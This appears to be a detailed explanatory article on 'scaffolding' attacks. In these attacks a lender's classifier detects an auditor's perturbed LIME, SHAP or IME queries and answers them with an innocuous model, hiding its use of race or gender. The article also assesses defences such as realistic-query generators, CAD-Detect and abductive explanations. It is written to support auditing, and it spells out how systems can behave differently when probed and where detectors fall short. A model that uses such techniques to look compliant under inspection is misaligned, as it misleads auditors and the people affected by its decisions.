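- A variational autoencoder compresses a record into a short code and reconstructs it. Randomly switching off parts of the network during reconstruction yields a slightly different record each time.
- A radial basis function (RBF) network describes the data as a set of overlapping normal distributions, from which it draws new records.
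- A tree ensemble follows a random path through a decision tree fitted to the data and sets feature values along the way. At the end of the path, it draws the remaining values independently from the real records that ended up there.

They built these generators into LIME and SHAP and called the results gLIME and gSHAP. They also tested IME, an older method for estimating Shapley values. To measure a feature's contribution, IME puts the features in random order, picks a random record from the training data, and builds two inputs. In both, the features earlier in the order have the applicant's values and the later ones have the other record's values. The feature being measured has the applicant's value in one input and the other record's value in the second. IME averages the difference in the model's output over many such pairs.

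The next table shows how often each explainer ranked the sensitive feature first when the innocuous model used one harmless feature. Where there are two figures, the first is for an owner who trained the detector on the unmodified explainer's queries, and the second is for an owner who used the same generator as the auditor.

| Explainer | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
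| LIME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gLIME, autoencoder | 68% / 49% | 0% / 0% | 5% / 26% |
| gLIME, RBF network | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| gLIME, tree ensemble | 100% / 100% | 100% / 92% | 0% / 0% |
| SHAP | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| gSHAP, autoencoder | 45% / 21% | 19% / 25% | 12% / 16% |
| gSHAP, RBF network | 84% / 10% | 17% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| gSHAP, tree ensemble | 93% / 20% | 28% / 0% | 24% / 0% |
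| IME | 77% | 67% | 8% |
| gIME, autoencoder | 51% / 46% | 25% / 28% | 28% / 17% |
| gIME, tree ensemble | 77% / 75% | 60% / 64% | 0% / 0% |

The tree ensemble makes LIME robust on COMPAS and German Credit, even against an owner who uses the same generator. The RBF network appears to work equally well, but when the owner also uses it, gLIME never ranks the sensitive feature first. An auditor who tests a defence only against an owner who doesn't use the same generator may therefore trust it too much. The autoencoder does badly in most settings, which Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute to poorly chosen parameters.

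gSHAP has a weakness that gLIME lacks. gLIME submits complete artificial records, whereas gSHAP takes some values from the artificial record and the rest from the applicant. Both records may be realistic while the mixture is not. Generating the artificial records close to the applicant should reduce this problem, and on Communities and Crime that version of the tree ensemble ranked the white share first for 65% of communities, compared with 24% for the version in the table. But when the owner trained the detector with the tree ensemble too, the figure fell to 3%.

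None of the generators gave gLIME or gSHAP reliable protection on the Communities and Crime dataset. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja believe that the generators don't reproduce the exact links between features, such as population shares that must add up to 1, and that the detector can learn these links approximately.

Unmodified IME resists the attack well on COMPAS and German Credit. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that it is the most robust of the three methods and recommend it for sensitive uses. It is probably more robust partly because its replacement values come from real records, whereas SHAP used cluster centres in these experiments. With eight features, one in eight IME inputs is a complete real record.

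On Communities and Crime, however, IME ranked the white share first for only 8% of communities. That rose to 57% when the innocuous model used two harmless features, as expected, since the two features split the harmless attribution between them. The tree ensemble lowered these figures to 0% and 12%. A generator can therefore make an explainer easier to fool if the records it produces are less realistic than the real ones they replace.

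IME also needs many more queries than LIME, which commonly uses 5,000. To explain a random forest's prediction on COMPAS, IME took about 45,000 pairs of inputs on average, or 90,000 queries. The tree ensemble reduced this by about 40%, with a slightly larger error. A lender could reasonably object to tens of thousands of queries about one applicant, and they would be hard to disguise as ordinary business.

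The owner has to guess which generator the auditor uses, and a wrong guess can expose the classifier's bias. On COMPAS, a detector trained on the autoencoder's records failed to recognise LIME's ordinary noise, and LIME ranked race first for 99.7% of defendants. But Saito and colleagues found that a detector trained on their generator's records fooled LIME completely. Keeping her generator secret therefore gives an auditor some protection, but she can't rely on it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained each detector against a single generator, so their results don't show how well a detector trained on records from all three generators would work.

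### The price for the owner

How often race ranks first understates the effect of realistic queries. When the owner and the explainer both used the tree ensemble, gSHAP ranked race first for 20% of COMPAS defendants, less often than ordinary SHAP did, but the owner's detector also raised far more false alarms. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured both effects in their cutoff experiment on COMPAS. The table compares ordinary SHAP with the modified explainers, again with one harmless feature.

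| Cutoff | SHAP: biased model decides | SHAP: race first | gSHAP: biased model decides | gSHAP: race first | gLIME: biased model decides | gLIME: race first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 39% | 62% | 71% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 22% | 43% | 21% | 54% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 19% | 36% | 8% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 13% | 31% | 4% | 14% | 0% |

The gSHAP and gLIME columns show results for an owner who uses the same tree ensemble as the auditor. Against ordinary SHAP, the owner can let the biased model decide 71% of cases while race ranks first for 13% of defendants. Against gSHAP, the biased model decides only 62% of cases at the lowest cutoff, and race still ranks first for 71% of defendants.

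In the gLIME columns, the auditor's explainer exposes the bias for three quarters of defendants at a cutoff of 0.5 and for none at 0.6, so the perfect score in the earlier table depended on the owner's choice of cutoff. But at 0.6 the owner hides the bias mainly by giving up most of the biased decisions. The biased model decides only 28% of cases, and the innocuous model agrees with it on about half of the others by chance, so fidelity is about 64%. The innocuous model alone would reach about 50%.

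Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja say that authorities that inspect models need good generators, and that the law should require access to the training data of sensitive models. In their experiments, they trained the explainers and the detectors on the same records. A regulator who gets the records from a lender would have to check that they are genuine, because a generator trained on an altered sample would produce queries that the lender could recognise.

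### How far the explanations of honest models change

A new explainer is of little use if it misdescribes models that were not designed to fool explainers. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja explained four ordinary classifiers with the original and modified methods, on COMPAS, a set of radar measurements and an artificial dataset, and recorded the average absolute change in a feature's attribution.

On COMPAS, the tree ensemble changed LIME's attributions by 0.08 to 0.12 per feature, depending on the classifier. These changes are large, since LIME gave race an attribution of only 0.42 in magnitude for a model that used nothing else. The same generator changed SHAP's attributions by 0.01 to 0.03 and IME's by 0.01 to 0.02. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja call the changes to SHAP and IME almost negligible, which is fair for most of their results, but on the artificial dataset the autoencoder changed SHAP's attributions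 by up to 0.09.

The modification of LIME that is most robust on COMPAS therefore also changes LIME's explanations of honest models considerably. The comparison can't show which explanation is better, because nobody knows the correct attributions for these classifiers. Saito and colleagues used a different check, precision, which measures how often the model gives the same prediction to other inputs that share the features an explanation names. CTGAN-LIME's precision was between 2 points lower and 3 points higher than LIME's on the three datasets. But two explanations can have the same precision and still name different features.

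### Nearby records

An auditor can also make SHAP's inputs more realistic without a generator. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background records that resemble the applicant. The payoff of a coalition becomes a weighted average:

$$v_\sigma(S)=\frac{\sum_{b\in B}w_b\,h(x_S,b_{\bar S})}{\sum_{b\in B}w_b},\qquad w_b=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S},b_{\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

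The distance *D* compares the applicant's values with the replacement values, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. If the replacement price for a large house comes mainly from other large, expensive houses, few implausible combinations receive much weight. With a very large bandwidth, the method is ordinary KernelSHAP. The auditor can try many bandwidths without querying the model again, because only the weights change.

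Changing LIME's weights did not help against scaffolding, because LIME's noise makes even nearby inputs recognisable. SHAP's nearby inputs contain ordinary values that fit together, which should make them harder to recognise. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues confirmed that detectors became significantly worse as Neighbourhood SHAP's bandwidth shrank. They also rebuilt the attack on COMPAS and explained the predictions for ten randomly chosen defendants. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the harmless feature had no effect in Neighbourhood SHAP's explanations, and race had a larger share of the total attribution than under KernelSHAP. Ten defendants from one dataset are too few to estimate how often the defence would fail.

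Small bandwidths also shrink the attributions. In the earlier example, where a lender approves only men and the background sample has 69 men and 31 women, SHAP gave gender an attribution of −0.69 for a woman. If gender is coded as 0 or 1 and distance is measured on gender alone, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives each man a weight of 0.018, and the attribution becomes −0.04. Gender still accounts for all of the attribution, which is why Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compare shares of the total. But an auditor who looked only at the size of the attribution might dismiss it as noise.

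The method's attributions also have a different meaning, because it compares the applicant with similar people instead of with everyone. In a model of daily bicycle rentals, SHAP gave a hot day's temperature a positive attribution, since people rent more bicycles on warm days. Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one, because extra heat slightly reduces rentals on days that are already hot. Both attributions are correct, and the auditor has to decide which comparison she needs. Carmichael and Scheirer say it is unclear whether Neighbourhood SHAP keeps SHAP's properties and how good its explanations are. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues maintain that all the Shapley axioms still hold.

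### Logical rules and the shape of the data

Some unrealistic inputs break rules that an auditor could write down. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, by Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, introduces CLIME, a version of LIME that accepts such rules as logical formulas. CLIME then draws perturbed inputs uniformly, or nearly so, from all those that obey the rules. For a bank's marketing data, one rule requires that a client with no previous contacts has no date of last contact, and another requires that students be unmarried and under 35. Adding these rules changed two of the explanation's top five features.

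Shrotri and colleagues report that constraints can detect and foil scaffolding attacks. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, however, an expert has to write the constraints by hand, and the method works only with discrete data. That would exclude Communities and Crime, whose features are continuous, even though a constraint that population shares add up to 1 would address the problem that made the learned generators fail.

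Rules also exclude only impossible records, so they still allow improbable ones such as large, cheap houses. If houses with matched and mismatched sizes and prices are all possible, uniform sampling produces them equally often, and a detector can do as well as it did when SHAP drew size and price independently.

CLIME can also estimate, within a guaranteed margin of error, how often its linear explanation agrees with the model. This is useful if the model treats real and perturbed inputs alike. But the estimate, like LIME's own quality measure, relies on perturbed inputs, so for a scaffolded classifier it could certify an explanation of the innocuous model.

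*EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) considers the direction in which an explainer moves a real record. Real records often lie close to a surface within the space of all possible records, because their features are linked. Vu and colleagues show that perturbing records at right angles to this surface better preserves the overall shape of the data, meaning its clusters, loops and gaps. According to the paper, this improves explanations and helps explainers overcome the attack. The auditor needs enough real records to estimate the surface. Preserving the overall shape also may not make each record look real, because a step at right angles takes the record off the surface and a detector checks records one at a time.

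### Conditional Shapley values

The most thorough way to make SHAP's inputs realistic is to follow Lundberg and Lee's original definition and draw the absent features from their distribution given the present ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest something similar as future work: keep the applicant's chosen values and let the tree ensemble generate the rest. The payoff of a coalition is then the model's average output over real cases that share those values,

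$$v_c(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

and the attributions calculated from it are conditional Shapley values. Ordinary SHAP, which ignores the link between present and absent features, estimates marginal Shapley values.

If applicants come from the input distribution and the explainer draws the absent features from their true distribution given the present ones, the completed records also follow the input distribution. The total variation distance between the two is then 0, so a detector that sees a single record can only guess. In practice, the auditor has to estimate these conditional distributions for every coalition, and the owner may still notice a series of queries that share many values.

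The cost is that conditional values can't always tell which feature the model uses. Suppose race and neighbourhood each take the value 0 or 1, each value has probability one half, and the two features always coincide. The model returns the value of race and ignores neighbourhood. For a person with both values equal to 1, the average output before anything is known is 0.5. Learning her race raises it to 1, and so does learning her neighbourhood, because everyone in that neighbourhood has the same race. Averaged over the two orders, the attributions are

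$$\phi_{\text{race}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25,\qquad \phi_{\text{neighbourhood}}=0.25.$$

A model that uses only neighbourhood has the same conditional values, so an auditor who treated an attribution of 0.25 to race as proof that a model uses race would wrongly accuse a lender whose model ignores it. Marginal values would distinguish the two models, because each model would get 0.5 for the feature it uses and 0 for the other. But to calculate them, SHAP has to query the model with inputs describing people whose race and neighbourhood don't match. No such people exist, so a detector can recognise all of these queries.

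The conflict varies in degree when the two features coincide only sometimes. The table shows the conditional values for a model that uses only race.

| Race and neighbourhood agree for | Race | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of people | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If TV is the distance between real people and records with independently drawn features, the gap between the two attributions is

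$$\phi_{\text{race}}-\phi_{\text{neighbourhood}}=\tfrac12-\mathrm{TV}.$$

In this example, as marginal SHAP's queries become easier to detect, the auditor has more reason to switch to conditional values but can learn less from them about which feature the model uses.

gLIME faces the same problem. If its generator reproduces the coincidence perfectly, race and neighbourhood have identical values in every input, and no regression can separate them. LIME's penalty on large coefficients would then divide the credit equally.

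Researchers disagree about whether shared credit is a fault. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that conditional values are controversial because features unrelated to the model's output can receive credit. In *Shapley-Based Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) consider marginal values more dangerous because they can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. If neighbourhood stands in for race, an auditor concerned with effects may want race to receive credit, but that credit doesn't prove that the model relies on race.

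### Attempts to combine both properties

Frye and colleagues offer two ways of estimating conditional values. The first uses a generative model to fill in the absent features. The second trains a separate model to predict the original model's output from incomplete records. The second has an advantage against scaffolding because the auditor submits only complete real records to the lender and hides features only from her own model, so the lender's detector has no perturbed inputs to recognise. But the attributions are still conditional, so they don't separate race from neighbourhood.

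Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, argue that an owner can manipulate both marginal and conditional values through the model's behaviour on rare inputs. Their alternative replaces absent features with those of a baseline record *b* and multiplies the output by the probability of the resulting input:

$$v(S)=h(x_S,b_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,b_{\bar S}).$$

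The model's output on an impossible input has no effect on the explanation, whatever the owner makes the model return. However, with the record (0, 0) as the baseline, race and neighbourhood again receive 0.25 each for the race model if the two always coincide. If they agree for 90% of people, race receives 0.25 and neighbourhood 0.20, so most of the ambiguity about which feature the model uses remains.

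*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) keeps the marginal approach but restricts it to a region where real data occur. Its method, ManifoldShap, sets the present features to the applicant's values, draws the others independently of them, and leaves out inputs outside the region. When race and neighbourhood always coincide, this excludes every input where they differ, and both features receive 0.25. But if they coincide for 90% of people and the region includes the inputs where they differ, ManifoldShap gives race 0.5 and neighbourhood 0, just as marginal SHAP would for a model without a detector.

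When race and neighbourhood coincide perfectly, no explainer that submits only real combinations can distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses neighbourhood. Both models return the same output for every real person, so the explainer has to give them the same explanation. To distinguish them, it must submit a combination that never occurs, and the owner can return any output for such a combination without changing a real decision.

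When features coincide for 90% of people, the owner has less freedom, because a detector that flags mismatched records sends the other 10% to the innocuous model. If an auditor using ManifoldShap draws the region well, every input inside it resembles real applicants, so the owner can falsify the explanation only by letting the innocuous model decide for those applicants too. A region drawn too widely includes inputs that the detector can flag without affecting real applicants, while one drawn too narrowly excludes the unusual applicants whose records could have shown which feature the model uses.

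## Detecting a model that answers perturbed inputs differently

An auditor can look for the switch between the two models instead of making her queries harder to recognise. A scaffolded classifier's outputs for perturbed inputs are often inconsistent with its outputs for similar real people. Carmichael and Scheirer built a defence on this mismatch, using a score for single outputs (KNN-CAD), a test of the whole model (CAD-Detect) and a filter that tries to repair the explanation (CAD-Defend).

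### Comparing an output with those for similar real records

Suppose the lender approves men and refuses women, and LIME alters a man's record so that his age becomes 28.6. The lender's detector recognises the query as perturbed, and the innocuous model refuses him because of his loan rate. The real applicants most like him are mostly men, whom the lender approved. The refusal is therefore unusual for applicants like him, and KNN-CAD computes a score from this comparison.

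1. The auditor submits real records that she has collected herself and stores the model's outputs.
2. For each query, she finds the *k* stored records nearest to it. Carmichael and Scheirer used 15, and measured distance as the sum of the differences in the rescaled features.
3. She divides these neighbours into those with the same output as the query and those with the other output, and calculates one distance for each group.
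4. She computes the score

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}.$$

If the query is at distance 1 from neighbours with the other output and distance 2 from neighbours with the same output, the score is 1/3 = 0.33, which is suspicious because the query is closer to records for which the model gave the other output. A group with no members counts as infinitely far away, so the score is 1 if all the neighbours have the query's output and 0 if none do. The method uses only the model's decisions, so it works even when the lender keeps its probabilities secret.

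The distance for a group can be the average, the median or the maximum over its members, and Carmichael and Scheirer's main experiments used the maximum. With the maximum, the score can look normal even when nearly all the neighbours have a different output from the query. For example, if 14 of the 15 neighbours have the other output, the farthest of them at a distance of 2, and the only one with the same output is at 1.5, the score is 2/3.5 = 0.57. In their tests on Communities and Crime, however, the choice between average, median and maximum made little difference to how well they could detect the attack.

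### The gap over a whole audit

One low score proves little, since even an honest model changes its output somewhere between approved and refused applicants. CAD-Detect therefore compares many scores. The auditor holds back some of her real records, generates the explainer's perturbed inputs around them, and scores both kinds. She plots each set of scores as a cumulative curve and subtracts the area under the curve for real inputs from the area for perturbed ones. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under such a curve is 1 minus the average score, so the gap is

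$$G=\bar s_{\text{real}}-\bar s_{\text{perturbed}}.$$

If *G* reaches a chosen threshold, she concludes that the model switches. The table shows Carmichael and Scheirer's averages over ten runs.

| Explainer | Dataset | Biased model alone | Scaffolded, one harmless feature | Scaffolded, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| LIME | German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | not tested |
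| LIME | Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| SHAP | German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 | not tested |
| SHAP | Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Every attack produced a larger gap than the same biased model without a detector. A small gap is not evidence of fairness, because the models in the third column discriminate openly. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) likewise separates two tasks for an auditor: estimating how fair a model is and finding out whether the model she queries is the one in use.

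The size of the gap depends on how often the switch changes an output. When it does, the two groups of neighbours trade places and the score *s* becomes 1 − *s*. If the switch changes the output for a share *r* of the perturbed inputs, and the detector makes no false alarms, then

$$G(e)=G(f)+r\,(2\bar s-1),$$

where *s̄* is the average score that the biased model's outputs would have received on those inputs. A random harmless feature disagrees with the biased model about half of the time, so *r* is about 0.5 for LIME. The figures in the table then imply an *s̄* of about 0.69 on COMPAS but only 0.53 on Communities and Crime.

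A score of 0.53 is hardly better than chance, so the attack is very hard to detect on Communities and Crime. This is because the distance between two towns counts all 100 features, while the biased model uses only one. Once LIME has added noise to the others, the nearest real towns are of little use for predicting what the biased model would have returned, so a changed output no longer stands out.

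### Setting the threshold

Carmichael and Scheirer detected every attack without a false positive, but they knew which models were scaffolded. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 separated the scaffolded models from the unscaffolded ones. For LIME, only a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 worked, because the unscaffolded COMPAS model had a gap of 0.11 and the scaffolded Communities and Crime models had a gap of 0.12.

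Those figures are averages, and single runs varied around them with a standard deviation of about 0.01. If the variation is roughly normal, a threshold of 0.115 would wrongly flag the non-adversarial COMPAS model in about three runs out of ten and miss the attack on Communities and Crime about as often. The claim of perfect detection therefore holds for SHAP on these datasets but does not hold reliably for LIME.

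A separate threshold for each dataset would help. On COMPAS, for example, 0.2 lies far from both of LIME's averages. But the auditor doesn't know what gap the lender's model would have without a detector, so she has to get that figure from somewhere else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) similarly argues that in any audit, the auditor can detect manipulated answers only if she already has some idea of which answers are likely.

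For comparison, she could train several kinds of model on her real records, none with a detector, and measure their gaps with the explainer she plans to use. If they all fell between 0.05 and 0.10, a gap of 0.30 in the lender's model would be hard to explain without a detector. A gap of 0.12 would still be ambiguous, because the lender's model might be more irregular than any of hers. Carmichael and Scheirer's honest models each follow a single rule, so their figures don't show how much gaps vary among ordinary credit models.

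The threshold is even harder to set when the bias is moderate. If the biased and innocuous models disagree on only a tenth of perturbed inputs, the formula gives a LIME gap on COMPAS of about 0.15 instead of 0.30. To notice this, an auditor would have to know the gap for an honest model to within a few hundredths. On Communities and Crime, the gap would rise by less than 0.01.

### Real records and queries

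CAD-Detect needs real records that the model's owner did not choose. A lender that supplied the records could leave out the kinds of applicants its two models treat differently, and the outputs on perturbed inputs would then match those of their neighbours. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), which studies manipulated samples in fairness audits, advises auditors not to let the audited company select the sample freely, and finds that larger samples greatly reduce how much manipulation can go undetected. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that suitable records can be expensive or difficult to collect.

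The number of records also limits how precisely she can measure the gap. For an average over *N* queries, *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* gives the margin of error as

$$\epsilon=z_\alpha\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result and *z* depends on the confidence required. Suppose the auditor has 600 real records and, like Carmichael and Scheirer, holds back a tenth for comparison. If σ is 0.25, the average score on those 60 records has a margin of about 0.06 at 95% confidence, twice the difference that the attack on LIME made on Communities and Crime. The standard deviations from the ten runs probably don't include this uncertainty, since Carmichael and Scheirer trace the variation to the explainers' noise, the synthetic features and the detector's training, not to a fresh choice of people.

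She can reduce the problem by holding back more records. On COMPAS, KNN-CAD performed almost as well with 10% of the data as with far more. If that holds for her data, she could use 60 records as neighbours and 540 for comparison, which would cut the margin to about 0.02.

The number of perturbed inputs is less of a constraint. Carmichael and Scheirer found that the gap on COMPAS became stable once they used more than 1,000. Explaining the whole test set with LIME would take about three million queries, at 5,000 per defendant. They recommend limiting the query rate to avoid alerting the model's owner. At one query a minute, 1,000 perturbed inputs and 600 real ones would take about 27 hours.

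An owner might also notice many similar queries in a row and switch to the innocuous model for all of them, regardless of how the detector classifies each record. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest alternating variants of one applicant with variants of others. They did not test this against an owner who compares queries over a longer period.

### Attacks used only now and then

Carmichael and Scheirer did not consider an owner who uses the attack irregularly. They cite Schneider and colleagues, who found that infrequent manipulation of explanations can be hard to detect.

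An owner who switched at random on individual queries would lose the concealment before removing the gap. By the gap formula, switching on half of the recognised queries would halve *r* and reduce LIME's gap on COMPAS from 0.30 to about 0.2. But half of the queries would then reach the biased model, and by the mixing formula for LIME, race returns to first place at that point.

An owner whose model answered perturbed inputs differently for only some applicants would fare better, because the explanations for those applicants would still be false. But in a broad audit, the remaining explanations would expose the bias. The danger is greatest when the owner can guess which few cases the auditor will explain, and an average over the whole audit could then miss the attack.

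CAD-Detect also doesn't cover models that conceal a feature without switching. In *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2026) accept that CAD-Detect reliably flags scaffolding, but claim that concealment trained into a single network leaves almost no gap for it to detect.

A large gap may also have an innocent cause. Carmichael and Scheirer note that a company might disguise its model to protect privacy, or to stop competitors from copying it through repeated queries. The auditor would still have reason not to trust LIME or SHAP on that model.

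### Filtering out suspicious queries

CAD-Defend uses the same scores to correct an explanation. Before LIME or SHAP fits its formula, the auditor scores every perturbed input, discards those that score below a threshold (0.75 in the experiments) and draws new ones until enough remain. Ideally, the classifier's outputs on the remaining inputs match those the biased model would have given.

Carmichael and Scheirer judged the result by the same rank correlation they had used to measure the attack's damage. Where the table has two figures, the first is for one harmless feature and the second is for two.

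| Explainer | Dataset | No attack | Attack | Attack, with CAD-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | COMPAS | 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| LIME | German Credit | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| LIME | Communities and Crime | 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.31 |
| SHAP | COMPAS | 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.28 / 0.26 |
| SHAP | German Credit | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | Communities and Crime | 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.30 |

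The filter restored most or all of the lost accuracy. It was weakest for LIME on Communities and Crime with one harmless feature, where the white share ranked second more often but did not rank first more often. CAD-Detect still flagged that model, with a gap of 0.12.

The repair restored the order of the attributions more reliably than their sizes. Carmichael and Scheirer also calculated the average squared difference between the repaired attributions and those for the biased model alone, and describe the results as near zero. Most were 0.02 or less, but for LIME on COMPAS with one harmless feature it was 0.05, a typical error of 0.22 per attribution. That is large if the attributions are on the same scale as in Slack and colleagues' example, where race had an attribution of 0.42.

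On Communities and Crime, the repaired SHAP explanations scored higher than SHAP's explanations of the biased model when there was no attack. This is probably because the filter keeps queries whose outputs match those of similar real towns, so the explanation depends more on how the model handles real cases and less on how it handles unrealistic ones.

That dependence is a problem when two features always coincide, like race and neighbourhood in the earlier example. A query that gives them different values lies at distance 1 from real people of both kinds. If its neighbours include both kinds, it scores 0.5 whatever the model outputs, and the filter discards it. Only records in which the two features match remain, so CAD-Defend has the same ambiguity as explainers that sample realistic inputs.

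It also needs far more queries than CAD-Detect. The auditor has to complete a full set of perturbed inputs for every decision she explains, and if the filter discards 60% of them, she needs 2.5 times the usual number.

### Disagreement between explainers

An auditor can look for signs of a switch by comparing explanations, without scoring any neighbours. For example, if the owner designed the switch to fool only LIME, SHAP would still rank race first, and the two explanations would clearly conflict. Comparing LIME with a version that uses realistic inputs could also expose this switch.

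Disagreement between the two explainers is weak evidence of a detector on its own, however. They weight perturbed inputs differently, so they can disagree even when the model has no detector, and Carmichael and Scheirer list inconsistency among the known faults of such tools. As with the gap, the auditor would need to know how often the explainers disagree on models without a detector. Agreement is no more conclusive, because the owner may have designed the model to fool both explainers.

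Chauhan and colleagues' SHLIME multiplies the LIME and SHAP attributions instead of comparing them, so a feature ranks high only if both explainers give it some weight. On COMPAS, its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's.

The mixing formula for LIME suggests why multiplying LIME and SHAP scores works against mediocre detectors. Suppose a detector built for LIME misses 20% of LIME's queries and does not affect SHAP. LIME gives race 0.084 and the synthetic feature 0.336, while SHAP gives them 0.5 and 0. The products are 0.042 for race and 0 for the synthetic feature, so race ranks first, although LIME alone would have ranked it second.

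If the detector catches every perturbed input, LIME assigns race an attribution of 0, and both products are 0. Sampling noise then determines the ranking, even though SHAP identified race correctly. Multiplying the two explanations also hides the conflict between them, which an auditor would have seen by comparing them. The product also loses the direction of an effect, because two negative attributions give a positive result.

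Chauhan and colleagues planned to build a detector against the combination but found the task too large for their project. They say this limits the strength of their results. They also leave open how well SHLIME explains models in ordinary use.

### Explanations that cover every possible input

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, tested a method that does not rely on a sample of perturbed inputs. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take.

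Their example is a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant aged 30 who wants an education loan, with a score of 750 and 60,000 in the bank, has three abductive explanations: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. Since one decision can have many such explanations, Biradar and colleagues combine them into a number for each feature in three ways:

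- The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but an explanation with *n* features contributes only 1/*n*.
- The responsibility index is 1/*n* for the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

For this applicant, credit score gets 1 on all three. Age gets 1 on the Holler-Packel index and 0.5 on the other two.

The guarantee has to hold for real records as well as artificial ones, so scaffolding can't easily satisfy it with a harmless feature alone. The earlier example had three features: race, a harmless feature *u* and a third feature. Real values are 1 or 2, and the detector recognises any record containing a 0 as artificial. SHAP attributed the output for the person (1, 1, 1) entirely to *u*. But fixing *u* does not guarantee that output, because a real person with *u* = 1 and the other race gets a different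 decision. Fixing race is not enough either, because setting *u* to 0 makes the detector switch to the innocuous model. The only abductive explanation is race and *u* together, which gives race the same importance as *u* and reveals the influence of both models.

Biradar and colleagues ran the scaffolding attacks on ten versions of COMPAS and German Credit. The table shows the average share of cases in which the sensitive feature ranked first. The Deegan-Packel results match those for the Holler-Packel index.

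| Attack built for | Dataset | The explainer itself | Responsibility | Holler-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | COMPAS | 0% | 91% | 82–83% |
| SHAP | COMPAS | 24% | 93% | 84% |
| LIME | German Credit | 0% | 60% | 53% |
| SHAP | German Credit | 2% | 25% | 18% |

The COMPAS results are strong. According to Biradar and colleagues, the cases in which race did not rank first are those the detector mistook for perturbed inputs, so the innocuous model decided them. The responsibility figures look better than they are because features can share first place. In the attack on LIME, for example, a synthetic feature also ranked first for about 60% of defendants.

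The main text reports that gender ranked first in over 87% of cases on German Credit, but that figure comes from a single version of the data. The table's averages are much lower, with standard deviations between 23 and 39 percentage points. For an attack built to fool SHAP, gender ranked first in at most a quarter of cases, about as often as the harmless loan rate. The evidence that the method resists scaffolding therefore comes mainly from COMPAS.

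An auditor who can only submit queries can't use this method, because no number of queries can establish what a model does on every possible input. Biradar and colleagues gave the structure of the whole classifier, including the detector's decision trees, to a logic solver that searches for sufficient sets of features. The number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, though their experiments took about 24 hours in total on a laptop. An auditor with access to the whole classifier could also check whether its code contains a second model.

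## What a clean perturbation test is worth as evidence

None of the defences works on every dataset, so an auditor whose test finds no sign of race or gender still has to decide how far to trust that result. Below, a result is clean if the test doesn't flag the sensitive feature, and incriminating if it does. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that an auditor has to check both whether an organisation's decisions break the law and whether it is disguising how it makes them. A clean perturbation test is good evidence that a lender's model ignores gender only if the auditor has some other reason to think the lender isn't disguising how it makes decisions.

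### Why more queries of the same kind don't help

If one lender uses the scaffolded classifier *e*, another uses the innocuous model ψ for everyone, and the detector recognises every query an auditor sends, then *e*(*z*) = ψ(*z*) each time. The auditor may choose each query in the light of earlier answers. She knows nothing about either lender at the start, so she sends both the same first query, and both return the same answer. She then has no reason to choose different second queries, and the same holds at every later step. Her records for the two lenders therefore stay identical however many queries she sends, and any rule she applies to them gives the same verdict for both.

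If her method uses random numbers, as LIME does, the argument holds for every possible draw. The probability of a clean result is therefore the same for both lenders:

$$P(\text{clean}\mid e)=P(\text{clean}\mid\psi).$$

This reasoning covers any tool, present or future, whose queries the detector recognises.

Real audits usually include some queries that the biased model answers. For example, SHAP runs the model on the applicant's own record, but an auditor can infer very little about the model's rule from a single decision. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that exactly half of all possible yes-or-no classifiers that ignore the forbidden features would return any given decision. Their proof pairs each classifier with its opposite, and exactly one of each pair returns that decision.

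The biased model also answers the perturbed inputs the detector misses, so the auditor's data contain traces of the bias. But if the detector misses only 2% of LIME's queries, race's attribution under the mixing formula falls from 0.42 to about 0.008, which is no larger than LIME's sampling noise.

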